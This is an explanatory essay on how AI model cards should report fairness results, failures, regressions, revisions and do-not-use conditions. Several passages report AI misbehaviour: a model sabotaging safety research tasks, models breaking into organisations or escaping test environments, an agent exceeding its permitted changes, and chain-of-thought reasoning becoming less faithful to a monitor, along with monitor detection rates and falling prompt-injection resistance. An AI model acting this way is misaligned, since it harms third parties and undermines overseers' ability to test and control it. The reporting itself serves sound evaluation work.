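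These results don't contradict the Astra card, because OpenAI measured whether answers followed its own rules for teenagers, while the institute counted referrals that its psychiatrists considered necessary. The teen product also launched two weeks before Astra, so the tests may have involved different models. But a parent who cares mainly about hotline numbers would learn more from the institute's figures. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, so the poor rating is hard to dismiss as a rival's attack.

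The dispute over parental alerts shows why a report should describe test conditions as well as user groups. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new teen accounts, and no parent account received an alert during sessions of up to an hour. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that four alerts arrived in broader testing, all from accounts with longer histories. OpenAI explained that a parent's account must be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive. Common Sense replied that this applied to some of its test accounts but not all. Separate results for new and old accounts would have helped parents, who might well try the alerts on the day they link the accounts.

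### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues, of the advertising technology company Criteo, propose a Fairness Card to accompany any release of a generative model (one that produces text, images or other content). They argue that results by group are often impossible to compare because the choice of prompts can determine the outcome.

The demonstration used one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four types of request about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. This produced 3,200 answers, which were scored by counting words associated with stereotypes. The table gives the rate for the religion and gender group with the worst result.

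| Type of request | Answers with stereotype words, worst group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| Summarise a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor using a 5% threshold would flag every group in tests with the story prompts and none in tests with the memos. When Vladimirova and colleagues combined all four types of request, the groups looked nearly identical.

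The gap between stories and memos is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between memos and the 5% line could be. Each group had only 200 answers per type of request, and a rate of 4% in 200 answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. Counting words is also a crude measure, since a listed word may be harmless in a story. Still, the experiment shows that a card with a bias score should describe the prompts used to measure it.

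A Fairness Card has eight mandatory fields. The developer would identify the model and any differences between it and the finished product, describe the intended users, and say which harms it tested for and whose view of harm it adopted. It would list the groups covered, explain how it defined them, and give results for pairs of characteristics, such as gender and religion. It would also publish the types of prompt, the number of answers per prompt, the scoring method and the reasons for any pass mark. The remaining fields cover attempts to reduce unfairness, the side effects of those attempts, and checks after release.

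The developer must also explain how it counted refusals. Suppose two groups each ask 100 questions. The model answers all 100 from the first group and gets 95 right. It refuses 40 from the second group and gets 57 of the other 60 right. If the developer leaves out refusals, both groups have a success rate of 95%, even though the model correctly answered only 57% of the second group's questions. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), cited in the proposal, found that refusal rates did differ by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation.

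Vladimirova and colleagues say their standard would be less urgent if large studies showed that conclusions about fairness stay the same across prompts and scoring methods, and that refusals don't systematically disadvantage some groups. Their own experiment is too small to settle this for current frontier models.

### Can a card cover everyone?

No card can report on every group. Dividing users by ten languages, four age bands, two sexes, whether they have a disability and whether they are in crisis gives 320 combinations. Testing each with 400 conversations would take 128,000 conversations and still leave out dialect, religion and occupation.

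A developer can state which groups it tested and name the main ones it didn't. An invented entry might read: "We tested refusals in English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, with 400 conversations in each. Native speakers wrote the prompts and judged the answers. We tested teenage users in English only, and we did not test Polish, regional dialects or use with a screen reader." A hospital with Polish patients would then know that it had to run its own test. Writing such an entry takes the developer very little work, and listing Polish as untested doesn't mean that Polish speakers should avoid the product.

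Small samples are a more serious problem. If a developer compares 320 groups with the average, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, about 16 groups will appear to differ by chance. A small sample can also hide a real problem, because a group with no failures in 20 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%. The developer should give the sample size and confidence interval for every group, choose the most important groups before the test, and repeat any surprising result with new prompts. It can still publish results for the other groups if it labels them as too uncertain to act on.

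Privacy limits what a developer can do with real users' data. To report failures by religion or disability, it would have to collect or guess facts that many people would rather not share. Even giving teenagers special protection requires estimating who is a teenager. Developers can avoid much of this by testing with invented users or paid volunteers, and they can test a language without knowing who speaks it. When only real data will do, a Fairness Card lets the developer combine groups or leave out very small ones, as long as the developer explains what is missing and how this limits the results. Leaving out small groups has a drawback, because their failures are also the hardest to see in an average.

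In reply to critics who expect a standard form to turn into box-ticking, Vladimirova and colleagues say that their card standardises what developers disclose and leaves people free to disagree about what is fair. They admit that a developer could pick prompts that make its model look good. A buyer can make this harder by asking for results on its own users' languages and typical requests, because the developer couldn't have chosen those in advance.

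## How should a card report failures and corrections?

When testers find failures, the card has to describe them well enough for a buyer to act on them. Many cards give only a general warning. According to thezvi, the short model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists limitations that all frontier models share, such as hallucinations (confident false statements), plus occasional slowdowns and timeouts. A warning that a model "may hallucinate" doesn't help a hospital, because it applies to every other model the hospital might buy.

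### What a failure report contains

A usable report describes what happened, in which version and setting, how often and out of how many trials, and how serious it was. It also gives the suspected cause, what the developer did about it, and the failure rate afterwards. For a hospital that wants help with letters to patients, an invented entry could read:

"We asked the 3 March version to write 600 letters from doctors' notes, with no filters on. It gave the wrong dose of a medicine in 18 of them, and two doctors judged that five of those mistakes could have caused serious harm. Most of the wrong doses came from notes that mentioned an old dose and a new one. We trained the model to ask which dose is current. The released version gave a wrong dose in 4 of 600 letters based on new notes."

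With this entry, the hospital can have a nurse check only the letters written from notes with two doses. If the developer had left out the cause, the hospital would have to check all the letters or trust all of them. The fall from 18 to 4 is larger than chance would usually produce, so the training probably helped.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* applies a similar standard to whole cards. An outside reader should be able to follow a card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigation and the remaining risk.

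A failure report also depends on a clear statement of what the model is for. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, discuss a proposed term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. They point out that a user who finds a problem has nothing to report it against if the card never states the intent. They also explain why a developer shouldn't list every bad answer separately. A widely used model that correctly refuses 99% of requests for toxic text will still produce a vast number of toxic answers, many with the same cause, so one entry for each cause is more useful.

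### Declines from an earlier model

A new model is often worse than the last one at something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports several such declines and explains some much better than others.

The best explanations concern the chain of thought. OpenAI has a second model, the monitor, read GPT-5.5's written reasoning and infer what influenced its answer. The monitor did worse than before on two sets of health questions, raising more false alarms on the first. OpenAI's staff read those cases and found that the monitor often mistook an answer GPT-5.5 had only considered for the one it chose. They rewrote the monitor's instructions, which helped only a little, and concluded that the decline was real but affected few cases.

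On the second set, the monitor missed cases where GPT-5.5 had relied on the patient's diagnosis. The model discussed that diagnosis warily and didn't visibly cite it as evidence, but overall it was more likely to choose it as its answer. OpenAI concluded that the model's reasoning had become less faithful, and hasn't yet reported a fix. A hospital would want to know this, because a doctor who checked the reasoning might not notice that the patient's guess had influenced the answer.

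OpenAI gives much less detail about prompt injection. In its test of attacks hidden in material from connected services, the score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The failure rate rose roughly eighteenfold, from about 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI published the scores without comment. thezvi called the analysis inadequate and argued that 0.998 was too high a score for a realistic test. If so, both models may fail more often in real use.

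In a test of difficult requests about extremism, the share of acceptable answers also fell without explanation, from 1.000 to 0.925. OpenAI writes that most declines in that group of tests weren't statistically significant, but it doesn't identify the exceptions or give the number of prompts. A score of 0.925 could mean three failures in 40 prompts, which could easily be chance, or 30 in 400, which would be too many to attribute to chance.

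Declines in safety can also be hard to find. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for reporting them "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". According to the review, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its behaviour. Resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm had also got worse. Anthropic did publish all this, but a buyer who read only the summary could have missed how serious it was. Readers also need the rates behind "seven times", since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% calls for a different response than a rise from 10% to 70%.

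An improved score can also hide serious failures. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could undo its own changes to a set of files without damaging the user's work. The score for preserving that work rose from 0.53 to 0.57, so the better model still failed in 43% of these deliberately difficult tests. For anyone planning to let the model tidy up shared files, that failure rate matters more than the improvement.

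### A bad result that may be a false alarm

OpenAI also compared how often GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking deceived users, using prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives, perhaps more for one model than the other, and promised to investigate.

That suspicion is reasonable, because if the process removes a name from the user's message and the model then mentions it, a grader might think the model made it up. OpenAI doesn't explain how the false positives arise, so this is only one possibility. But thezvi argues that a developer with no time to investigate has to assume the worst until it has investigated. This seems right for a buyer, because the only measurement available shows an increase.

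OpenAI did investigate another result in the same card. GPT-5.5's score on hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, and OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text. Its rules allow such translations, so these responses weren't failures. This is a useful correction, but OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores for any of the models, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 handles hateful content better than GPT-5.4 Thinking or only as well.

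Investigating only the bad results would make a model look safer than it is, because a developer that removes false alarms without looking for missed failures will correct only the grading mistakes that hurt the model's score. The card should therefore state whether anyone also checked a sample of the answers marked as safe.

### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination means that a model's training data included questions or answers from a test. If a model would normally get half the questions right on a 200-question test but was trained on the answers to 40 of them, it could get those 40 right and half of the other 160, for a score of 60%. Without those 40 questions, its score would be 50%. In a good disclosure, the developer names the affected tests, explains how it looked for overlap, and gives the score without the contaminated questions.

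Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did in the cards it compared, but that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details. A reader who saw only the latest card wouldn't know that those details had been dropped, so it helps to compare a developer's latest card with its earlier ones.

Developers can avoid much of the contamination problem by keeping tests private. OpenAI describes one of its biology tests for GPT-5.5 as uncontaminated because it wrote the questions with a partner and never published them. Another test converts 108 multiple-choice questions from a public dataset into questions that need a written answer. Experts scored 54% on that test, and GPT-5.5 scored lower. Contamination can't explain the gap because it would have raised the model's score.

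Refusals can also make a score too low. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, reported that frequent refusals limited what it could conclude from one test of the model as an agent. After correcting for refusals, it found performance similar to that of other frontier models. It also tested versions slightly different from the released one, and planned to rerun its tests and report any differences. A buyer should treat that result as provisional.

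OpenAI is less cautious about a protein test in the same card. The model sees five candidate proteins and isn't told that exactly one binds to the target. According to thezvi, the score fell from 3.5% to 0.4%, and OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 has minimal capability at the task. But picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. A score so far below that suggests that the model often named several proteins or none, so the test may measure how the model answers more than what it knows.

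Simula reports that Anthropic added a background security measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A customer or outside tester could mistake this deliberate restriction for a weakness in the model. The card should explain how to tell the two apart, or at least say which kinds of task the measure affects.

### Choosing the comparison model

A table can mislead even if every number in it is correct. The rows below, from the GPT-5.5 card, cover difficult requests, and each score is the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's rules.

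| Subject | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.966 | 0.941 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

OpenAI's full table covers nine subjects and shows the same four models in every row, so readers can see where GPT-5.5 does worse than an earlier model. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 Thinking in three subjects and GPT-5.1 Thinking in seven. A developer who wanted a flattering table could instead compare the new model with GPT-5.4 Thinking in the first two rows, switch to GPT-5.1 Thinking in the next two, and leave out extremism.

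thezvi considers sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the clearest case of Google switching comparison models to favour Argon. His account of the safety report's summary shows that Google does use two comparison models. It compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on forbidden content and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on prompt injection.

This supports the claim that the comparison changes, but not that Google changed it to hide bad results. Google may have had no obvious model to compare Argon with throughout. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro earlier in the year but moved on to Gemini 4 instead. The last Pro model was therefore fairly old, and the newer 3.8 model belonged to the smaller Flash line. Google could settle the question by publishing both models' scores in every row and marking any test it ran on only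 one. If Argon lost to the omitted model in most of the rows where Google switched, thezvi's explanation would be much more likely.

Comparing a new model with only one predecessor can mislead readers, even if the comparison is consistent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* names GPT-5.3 Instant as the main comparison model at the start, which makes it harder to change the comparison later without readers noticing. On requests about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.934, which is better than GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.925 but worse than GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.959. The card includes an extra column for GPT-5.2 Instant, so readers can see that the new model has recovered only part of the earlier drop.

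Some tables give only how much a result changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, for example, reports a change of −0.33% in an automated test of text safety. If that means percentage points, violations could have fallen from 0.5% to 0.17%, or from 20% to 19.67%.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on whether the card counts errors per claim or per answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its answers are only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it makes more claims in each answer. A hospital should use the second figure, since one wrong claim can spoil a letter.

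### What changed after publication

A card describes what the developer knew on a certain date, and people may have started using the model before then. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google appeared to publish its longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months after releasing the full version of the model. Early customers had to make their decisions without that report.

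Developers also revise cards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a last-updated date and a warning that Google may update such cards from time to time. OpenAI promised in its GPT-5.6 preview card to update the card for the general release. It also warned that scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. So if a reader compares one model's score in an April card with another's in a July card, part of the difference may come from a model update.

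On 24 April 2026, one day after publishing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI added information about safeguards for customers who build their own products on the model. A dated note describes the update but doesn't identify the new passages, so a customer who had read the first version would have to compare the two. The updated card still contained the promise to investigate fabricated facts. It also still gave two different average lengths for GPT-5.5's answers in the same health test, 3,818 characters in the table and 3,893 in the text. That mistake is harmless, but a change log should record even small corrections so that readers know which number to use.

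Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied how well developers explain such changes. The study covers safety frameworks and excludes system and model cards because they report what a developer did at one point in time. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, how strong the duty was, or which result would trigger it. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

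Developers did not explain 64% of the material changes. They didn't mention 30% at all, and for the other 34% they mentioned the subject but not what had changed. Three quarters of all the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers failed to explain weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% compared with 52%).

Longer explanations didn't necessarily help, but those that listed more separate edits left fewer changes unexplained. The most reliable format was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published a redline that showed all five material changes in one revision. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced under the same web address or version label without assigning a new version number.

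The exact percentages are uncertain because a Claude model did the first round of coding, even though Anthropic's framework was among the documents. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, and nobody else coded them independently. The study also doesn't measure how often developers change cards without saying so, since it covers frameworks, which contain promises, and cards mostly contain results. But a buyer can use the same method by saving each version of a card and checking whether the developer's note mentions every difference. Zhu also stored a digital fingerprint of each file, which makes it easy to tell if the file has changed under the same name.

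### Did the July 2026 incidents change any cards?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* calls the tactics "unexpectedly dangerous". If the developers hadn't expected this behaviour, the cards for those models couldn't have warned customers about it properly.

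It is unclear whether either company revised those cards. Both applied what they had learned to the cards for later models. OpenAI added the hidden-answer test for Astra, and Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But a customer who still uses an older model has little reason to read the card for a newer one.

A revision could be short, giving the model versions involved, the number of runs, the instructions and tools the models had, and the protections that were missing. It should also identify any conclusion in the original card that the developer no longer holds, and explain whether the same failure could happen in a customer's product. That depends on what the product lets the model do, since an agent with internet access and few restrictions may be able to attack a stranger's server, but a model that only writes letters can't.

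Engadget cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Google's October safety report on Argon has a long chapter on loss of control, but a customer using an earlier Gemini model needs to know whether that model was involved.

### Does a long list of failures mean a worse model?

A developer that describes every failure in detail also gives critics and journalists something to write about. Simula's strongest criticism of Anthropic used findings that Anthropic had published itself. Simula could not have criticised the sevenfold increase if Anthropic had left out the UK institute's result.

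Publishing very little also draws criticism. Google's thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro got bad press, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* noted similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4. thezvi called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" next to Anthropic's. But complaints about missing information are usually vaguer than complaints about a published failure, so the incentive probably still favours saying less. A developer may also publish no card at all. According to Fortune, OpenAI released no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model.

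The first thing to look for in a list of failures is the number of trials. A list may be long because the developer tested thoroughly, because the model is bad, or both. If one company finds 10 failures in 200 trials and another finds 40 in 4,000 similar trials, the second company's list is four times as long, but its model fails a fifth as often.

It also helps if the developer runs a new test on the old model. If both models fail equally often, the test has revealed an existing problem, but if only the new model fails, the new model is probably worse. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking using a coding simulation like the one it later ran on Astra. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, for example by ignoring limits on which changes it could make, or by acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor, and 0.01% of both models' runs reached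 the second-highest level of severity. Since both models had the same tasks and monitor, more thorough testing can't explain the increase.

The quality of the monitor also matters, because a better one finds more failures in the same model. OpenAI tested its monitor repeatedly on 21 real cases of serious misbehaviour, and it rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. It gave that rating to only 69% of borderline cases. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still detected 95% of the serious cases but rated fewer than half of them as serious, and human reviewers mainly look at cases with that rating. If a card reports few failures and gives no such figures, the low count may reflect a weak monitor.

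Outside results can also help separate the explanations. If independent testers find many serious failures that a developer's short list omits, the developer probably didn't look hard enough or didn't report what it found. If they test several companies' models with the same method and the model with the longest list does best, its list is probably long because its developer tested carefully. thezvi suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google should all run every test that any of them runs. A company that invented a revealing test would then not be the only one with bad results to publish.

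## What do stated do-not-use conditions add?

A developer that knows where its model fails can warn buyers not to use it there. The toy labels that inspired such warnings can specify both who is at risk and why, as in "Not suitable for children under three: small parts." AI developers usually write much broader warnings, and they often mix them with contract terms.

### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The messages arrive in English and Polish. The clinic might find any of these invented sentences in a developer's documents:

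| Sentence | Kind of statement | What the clinic learns | If the clinic goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Designed for office work and customer service." | Intended use | What the developer built the model for and hopes to sell it for | It breaks no rule, but the developer's results may not apply, and the clinic and its patients bear the risk. |
| "We did not test the model on messages from patients." | Use outside what was tested | Where the developer's evidence stops | Nobody knows how well the sorting works until the clinic runs its own test. |
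| "Customers may not use the model for medical decisions." | Use forbidden by contract | Which uses the developer won't answer for | It may lose its account, and it will find it harder to blame the developer if a patient comes to harm. |
| "The service does not answer detailed questions about pathogens." | Use blocked by safeguards or restricted access | What the product won't do for ordinary customers | It can't, unless it gets special access or defeats the block. Some harmless messages may be blocked too. |

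A developer may ban a use by contract or block it technically even when the model is good at it. For example, it may forbid customers to produce fake news because the model writes it well. A buyer who treats every restriction as a sign of poor performance will misread such cases.

Developers often combine several kinds of statement in one sentence. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* describes Co-Scientist, a tool that suggests experiments, as "not intended, validated or approved for clinical use". "Intended" is about purpose, "validated" is about evidence, and "approved" is presumably about regulators. "Validated" is the most useful to a clinic because it shows that Google claims no clinical evidence. But the clinic can't tell whether Google tried the tool on clinical work and got bad results or never tried it. The same terms make customers "solely responsible"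 for checking any output before they rely on it.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a form for people who share models on the company's site, keeps licence terms out of the section on uses. But its entry for out-of-scope use covers both uses the model "will not work for" and things users "ought not do" with it. Readers of a finished entry may not know whether the developer found that the model fails at a use or disapproves of that use. According to the template, lawyers and ethicists are particularly useful for writing this entry, while the people who trained the model are particularly useful for describing its technical limitations. If the lawyers never see the test results, they can only list uses that sound dangerous.

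### When a condition is informative

One way to judge a condition is to ask whether the developer would still have written it if its tests had gone differently. If a developer prints "not for high-risk uses" in every card, it does so whether the model sorts messages well or badly, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the clinic learns nothing from it. But a developer can honestly write "the model missed 9% of urgent messages in Polish" only if it ran the test and got that result. "We did not test Polish" is also informative, because a developer that had tested Polish couldn't honestly write it.

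A blanket ban mostly moves responsibility from the developer to the buyer. It is also hard to apply. A clinic manager might not consider sorting messages a medical decision, since a nurse will eventually read them all. A patient whose message about chest pain went unread until the evening would probably consider it one. If that patient sued, the developer could point to the ban, and the clinic could argue that the ban didn't cover sorting. The developer would have sold the model without testing it for sorting messages or telling the clinic what might go wrong.

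Some of this responsibility belongs with the clinic, which knows its patients and how quickly its staff read messages. Google Cloud similarly warns in its guidance that a customer's own use may bring further limitations. But the clinic can meet that responsibility only if the developer shares what it knows.

A requirement can be more useful than a ban. Anthropic says its Usage Policy contains both prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk uses. Google's policy apparently requires human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as healthcare, according to a machine-written summary published by ConductAtlas. That would at least give the clinic a control to put in place, but the clinic would still need to know which mistakes the nurse should look for to design it well.

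### Broad statements in Google's cards

thezvi summarizes the intended uses in the Gemini 4 Argon card as "everything where more intelligence pays off". The limitations are mostly the general ones described earlier, plus a more specific warning that the model's knowledge of some domains may be older than its March 2026 cutoff. A clinic would want to know whether medicine is one of those domains. thezvi also mentions a safety policy against medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, but that policy limits what the model should write and doesn't help a clinic decide whether to let the model rank messages.

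Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) shows how Google words such entries. Under "Acceptable Usage", Google refers to its prohibited use policy and lists four kinds of system that customers shouldn't build the model into. They are systems that:

- engage in dangerous or illegal activities;
- compromise the security of Google's or other people's services;
- engage in sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities;
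- engage in misinformation or misleading activities.

All four concern the customer's purpose, and none concerns a task the model does badly. The entry on intended use is partly an advertisement. Google calls it "Benefit and Intended Usage" and opens it by describing the model as its "most intelligent and adaptive" yet. Google explains in *Explore a model card* that the entry helps developers see a model's benefits relative to others.

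At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publishing its models' "appropriate and inappropriate use cases" (Fortune, 2025). California now also requires large developers to publish their general restrictions on use. A developer could satisfy either the commitment or the law with a list like the one above without telling the clinic anything about Polish.

The list of do-not-use conditions can be hard to find. The acceptable usage entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) contains only a reference to the 3.7 Flash card. That card refers readers to the one for 3.6 Flash, which refers them to the one for 3.5 Flash. A clinic considering 3.8 Flash therefore has to open at least four cards. The entry in the 3.8 card is also worded as if it were about 3.7 Flash, which suggests that someone copied it without checking.

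The 3.8 Flash card contains a result that could have become a useful condition. In an automated safety test across several languages, the new model did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash, while its score on the main text safety test improved by 0.4 points. Google DeepMind describes this as a slight regression outside English. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers in the safety tests and found that the apparent losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so the real decline may be small. But the result isn't under "Known Limitations", where a clinic with Polish patients would look for it, and the results table doesn't name the languages.

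Google could have added two sentences like these without new research: "Our automated test flagged more unsafe answers outside English than it did for 3.7 Flash. We found few serious cases, but customers who serve people in other languages should test those languages before switching."

### A condition nobody can enforce

Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives commands for doing this and lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. NVIDIA describes the range of intended uses in the Gemma 4 card as broad.

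Once a clinic has downloaded such a model, the developer has no account to suspend and no record of the messages the model receives. The clinic could also retrain the model, which might weaken its refusals. The developer can write "do not use for medical decisions" in an out-of-scope section, but it can't find out who ignores the advice or stop them.

A do-not-use condition that reports a test result loses much less of its value without enforcement than a bare prohibition does. A clinic that reads "the model missed a quarter of urgent messages in this group" has a good reason to change its plans, even if no one could punish it for going ahead. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on enforcement, so it has to persuade users through the out-of-scope section, and a test result does that better than a prohibition. The developer should also say which results depended on filters that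 don't come with the download.

Stated do-not-use conditions don't deter people who intend harm. A warning that the model is unreliable in Polish won't stop a scammer, and a request not to run scams is even less likely to.

### One model with two sets of rules

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Like the 5.2 pair, they are one model with different safeguards. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has the looser safeguards. At launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, according to tbreak.

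The block on biology requests therefore exists because the model is good enough at biology to help someone dangerous, not because it is bad at the subject. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life sciences benchmarks, including protein design and organic chemistry. By contrast, Anthropic's warning in the same card that "output quality varies by language" suggests a possible weakness, but Anthropic doesn't name the languages there or refer to the two multilingual tests later in the card.

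Someone who ignores a contract ban risks losing their account, whereas a filter that is too strict takes part of the service away from customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's filters will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests because it chose a wider safety margin. These filters make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

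A block could also change which model sorts the clinic's messages. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed blocked requests to a weaker model. If a patient's message about an infection triggered a similar filter, a model the clinic had never tested might rank it. The clinic can check this by counting how many of its test messages trigger the filters.

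Restricted access lets a developer forbid a use to most people while keeping some of its benefits. Google gave trusted cyber defenders a version of Argon without the cyber restrictions. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that the security firm Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed personal data in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google says earlier frontier models had missed the flaw. Wiz couldn't have used the model for this under a blanket ban on hacking tasks. But access depends on who the customer is as well as what they want to do, so a small foreign laboratory with an equally good purpose may have to wait.

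### The case for broad terms

Developers have good reasons to write do-not-use conditions broadly. People use a general-purpose model for far more tasks than anyone could list, and the same mistake can matter in one task and not in another. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of false information, which may be a high risk when someone asks about politics and a low one when they are writing fiction. The developer often can't see which the customer is doing.

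Broad terms also let a developer act against misuse that it didn't foresee. If a contract banned only a list of known scams, a customer who invented a new one could argue that the developer had no right to close the account. A ban on "misleading activities" would cover the new scam too.

This is a strong argument for a broad contract but a much weaker one for a vague card. The two documents serve different purposes, so a developer can forbid all misleading activities in the contract and still write in the card that the model misses urgent messages in Polish. The developer doesn't have to list every possible use in the card. It ran a limited number of tests and the model failed only some of them, so a list of conditions based on those failures can't be very long.

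Untested uses are harder to list because there is no end to them. As with untested languages, the developer can name just the main gaps, which are the untested uses it knows customers want. For example, a company that sells its model to clinics knows that clinics receive messages from patients, and many clinics serve patients in more than one language.

A specific warning might also lead customers to assume that everything else is safe. If a card warns only about Polish, a clinic with Hungarian patients may assume the model is safe for them. The list of tested languages largely removes this danger, and a vague warning would not have helped the clinic either.

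### Rewriting "not for medical decisions"

Suppose the developer has tested how well the model sorts patients' messages, using 400 urgent messages in English and 400 in Polish. The model wrongly marked 8 of the English messages (2%) and 36 of the Polish ones (9%) as routine. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 4% for English and 7% to 12% for Polish, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

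The developer then looks at the 36 mistakes. People often type Polish on their phones without its special letters, such as ą, ę and ł, which can turn one word into another. Of the 120 urgent messages typed that way, the model missed 30 (25%). It missed only 6 of the other 280 (2%), about the same rate as in English. With these invented results, the developer can replace "not for medical decisions" with a condition that the clinic can act on.

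| Part of the condition | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Sorting patients' messages into urgent and routine | Developer |
| Group | Patients who type Polish without its special letters | Developer |
| Reason | The model confuses words that differ only in those letters | Developer |
| Supporting result | The released version missed 30 of 120 urgent messages in this group, compared with 6 of 280 other Polish messages and 8 of 400 English ones | Developer |
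| Control | Software sends every Polish message without special letters to a nurse, who reads it within 30 minutes | Clinic |
| Responsible person | The head nurse, or a named deputy when she is away | Clinic |
| Evidence that would lift the condition | No more than 3 misses in 300 new urgent messages of this kind | Developer and clinic together |

The developer should also report how many routine messages the model marked as urgent, because a model that marks every message as urgent never misses an urgent one.

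The detail saves the clinic a lot of reading. Suppose it receives 800 English and 200 Polish messages a week, one in ten is urgent, and 60 of the Polish ones have no special letters. Without any control, the model would miss about 3.4 urgent messages a week. A nurse who takes a minute per message can read those 60 in an hour and prevent about 1.5 of the misses. To prevent the other 1.9, she would have to read the remaining 940 messages, which would take nearly 16 hours. If the developer had reported only the 9% for Polish as a whole, the clinic would probably have had her read all 200 Polish messages, which would take more than three hours a week.

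Whether the remaining misses are acceptable depends on the clinic. Derczynski and colleagues propose that anyone documenting a risk should record who may be affected and what else has to happen before harm occurs. A message in the wrong pile harms a patient only if the patient gets worse before someone reads it. A missed message waits a few hours at most if staff read the routine pile every afternoon, but if they read it only on Fridays, even the 2% miss rate for English may be too high.

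Their risk cards also include example prompts and answers, and the paper recommends leaving out the name of the model that produced them, because models change fast. This makes a risk card easy to reuse, so the clinic could share one on missed urgent messages with other clinics. But the clinic's do-not-use condition has to name the model version, because it is based on that version's test results. When the developer releases an update, the condition should stay in place until someone repeats the test on the new version.

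The last row of the table sets a fairly strict standard. Three misses in 300 would be a rate of 1%, and the true rate would probably be below 3%. The nurse reads every message in this group, so she can gather the evidence by recording whether the model ranked each one correctly. But only about six of those messages a week are urgent, so the clinic would need almost a year to collect 300. A developer with fifty such customers could collect them in a week if the clinics agreed to share results without patients' details. The developer could also pay Polish speakers to write realistic messages.

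### Getting people to follow the condition

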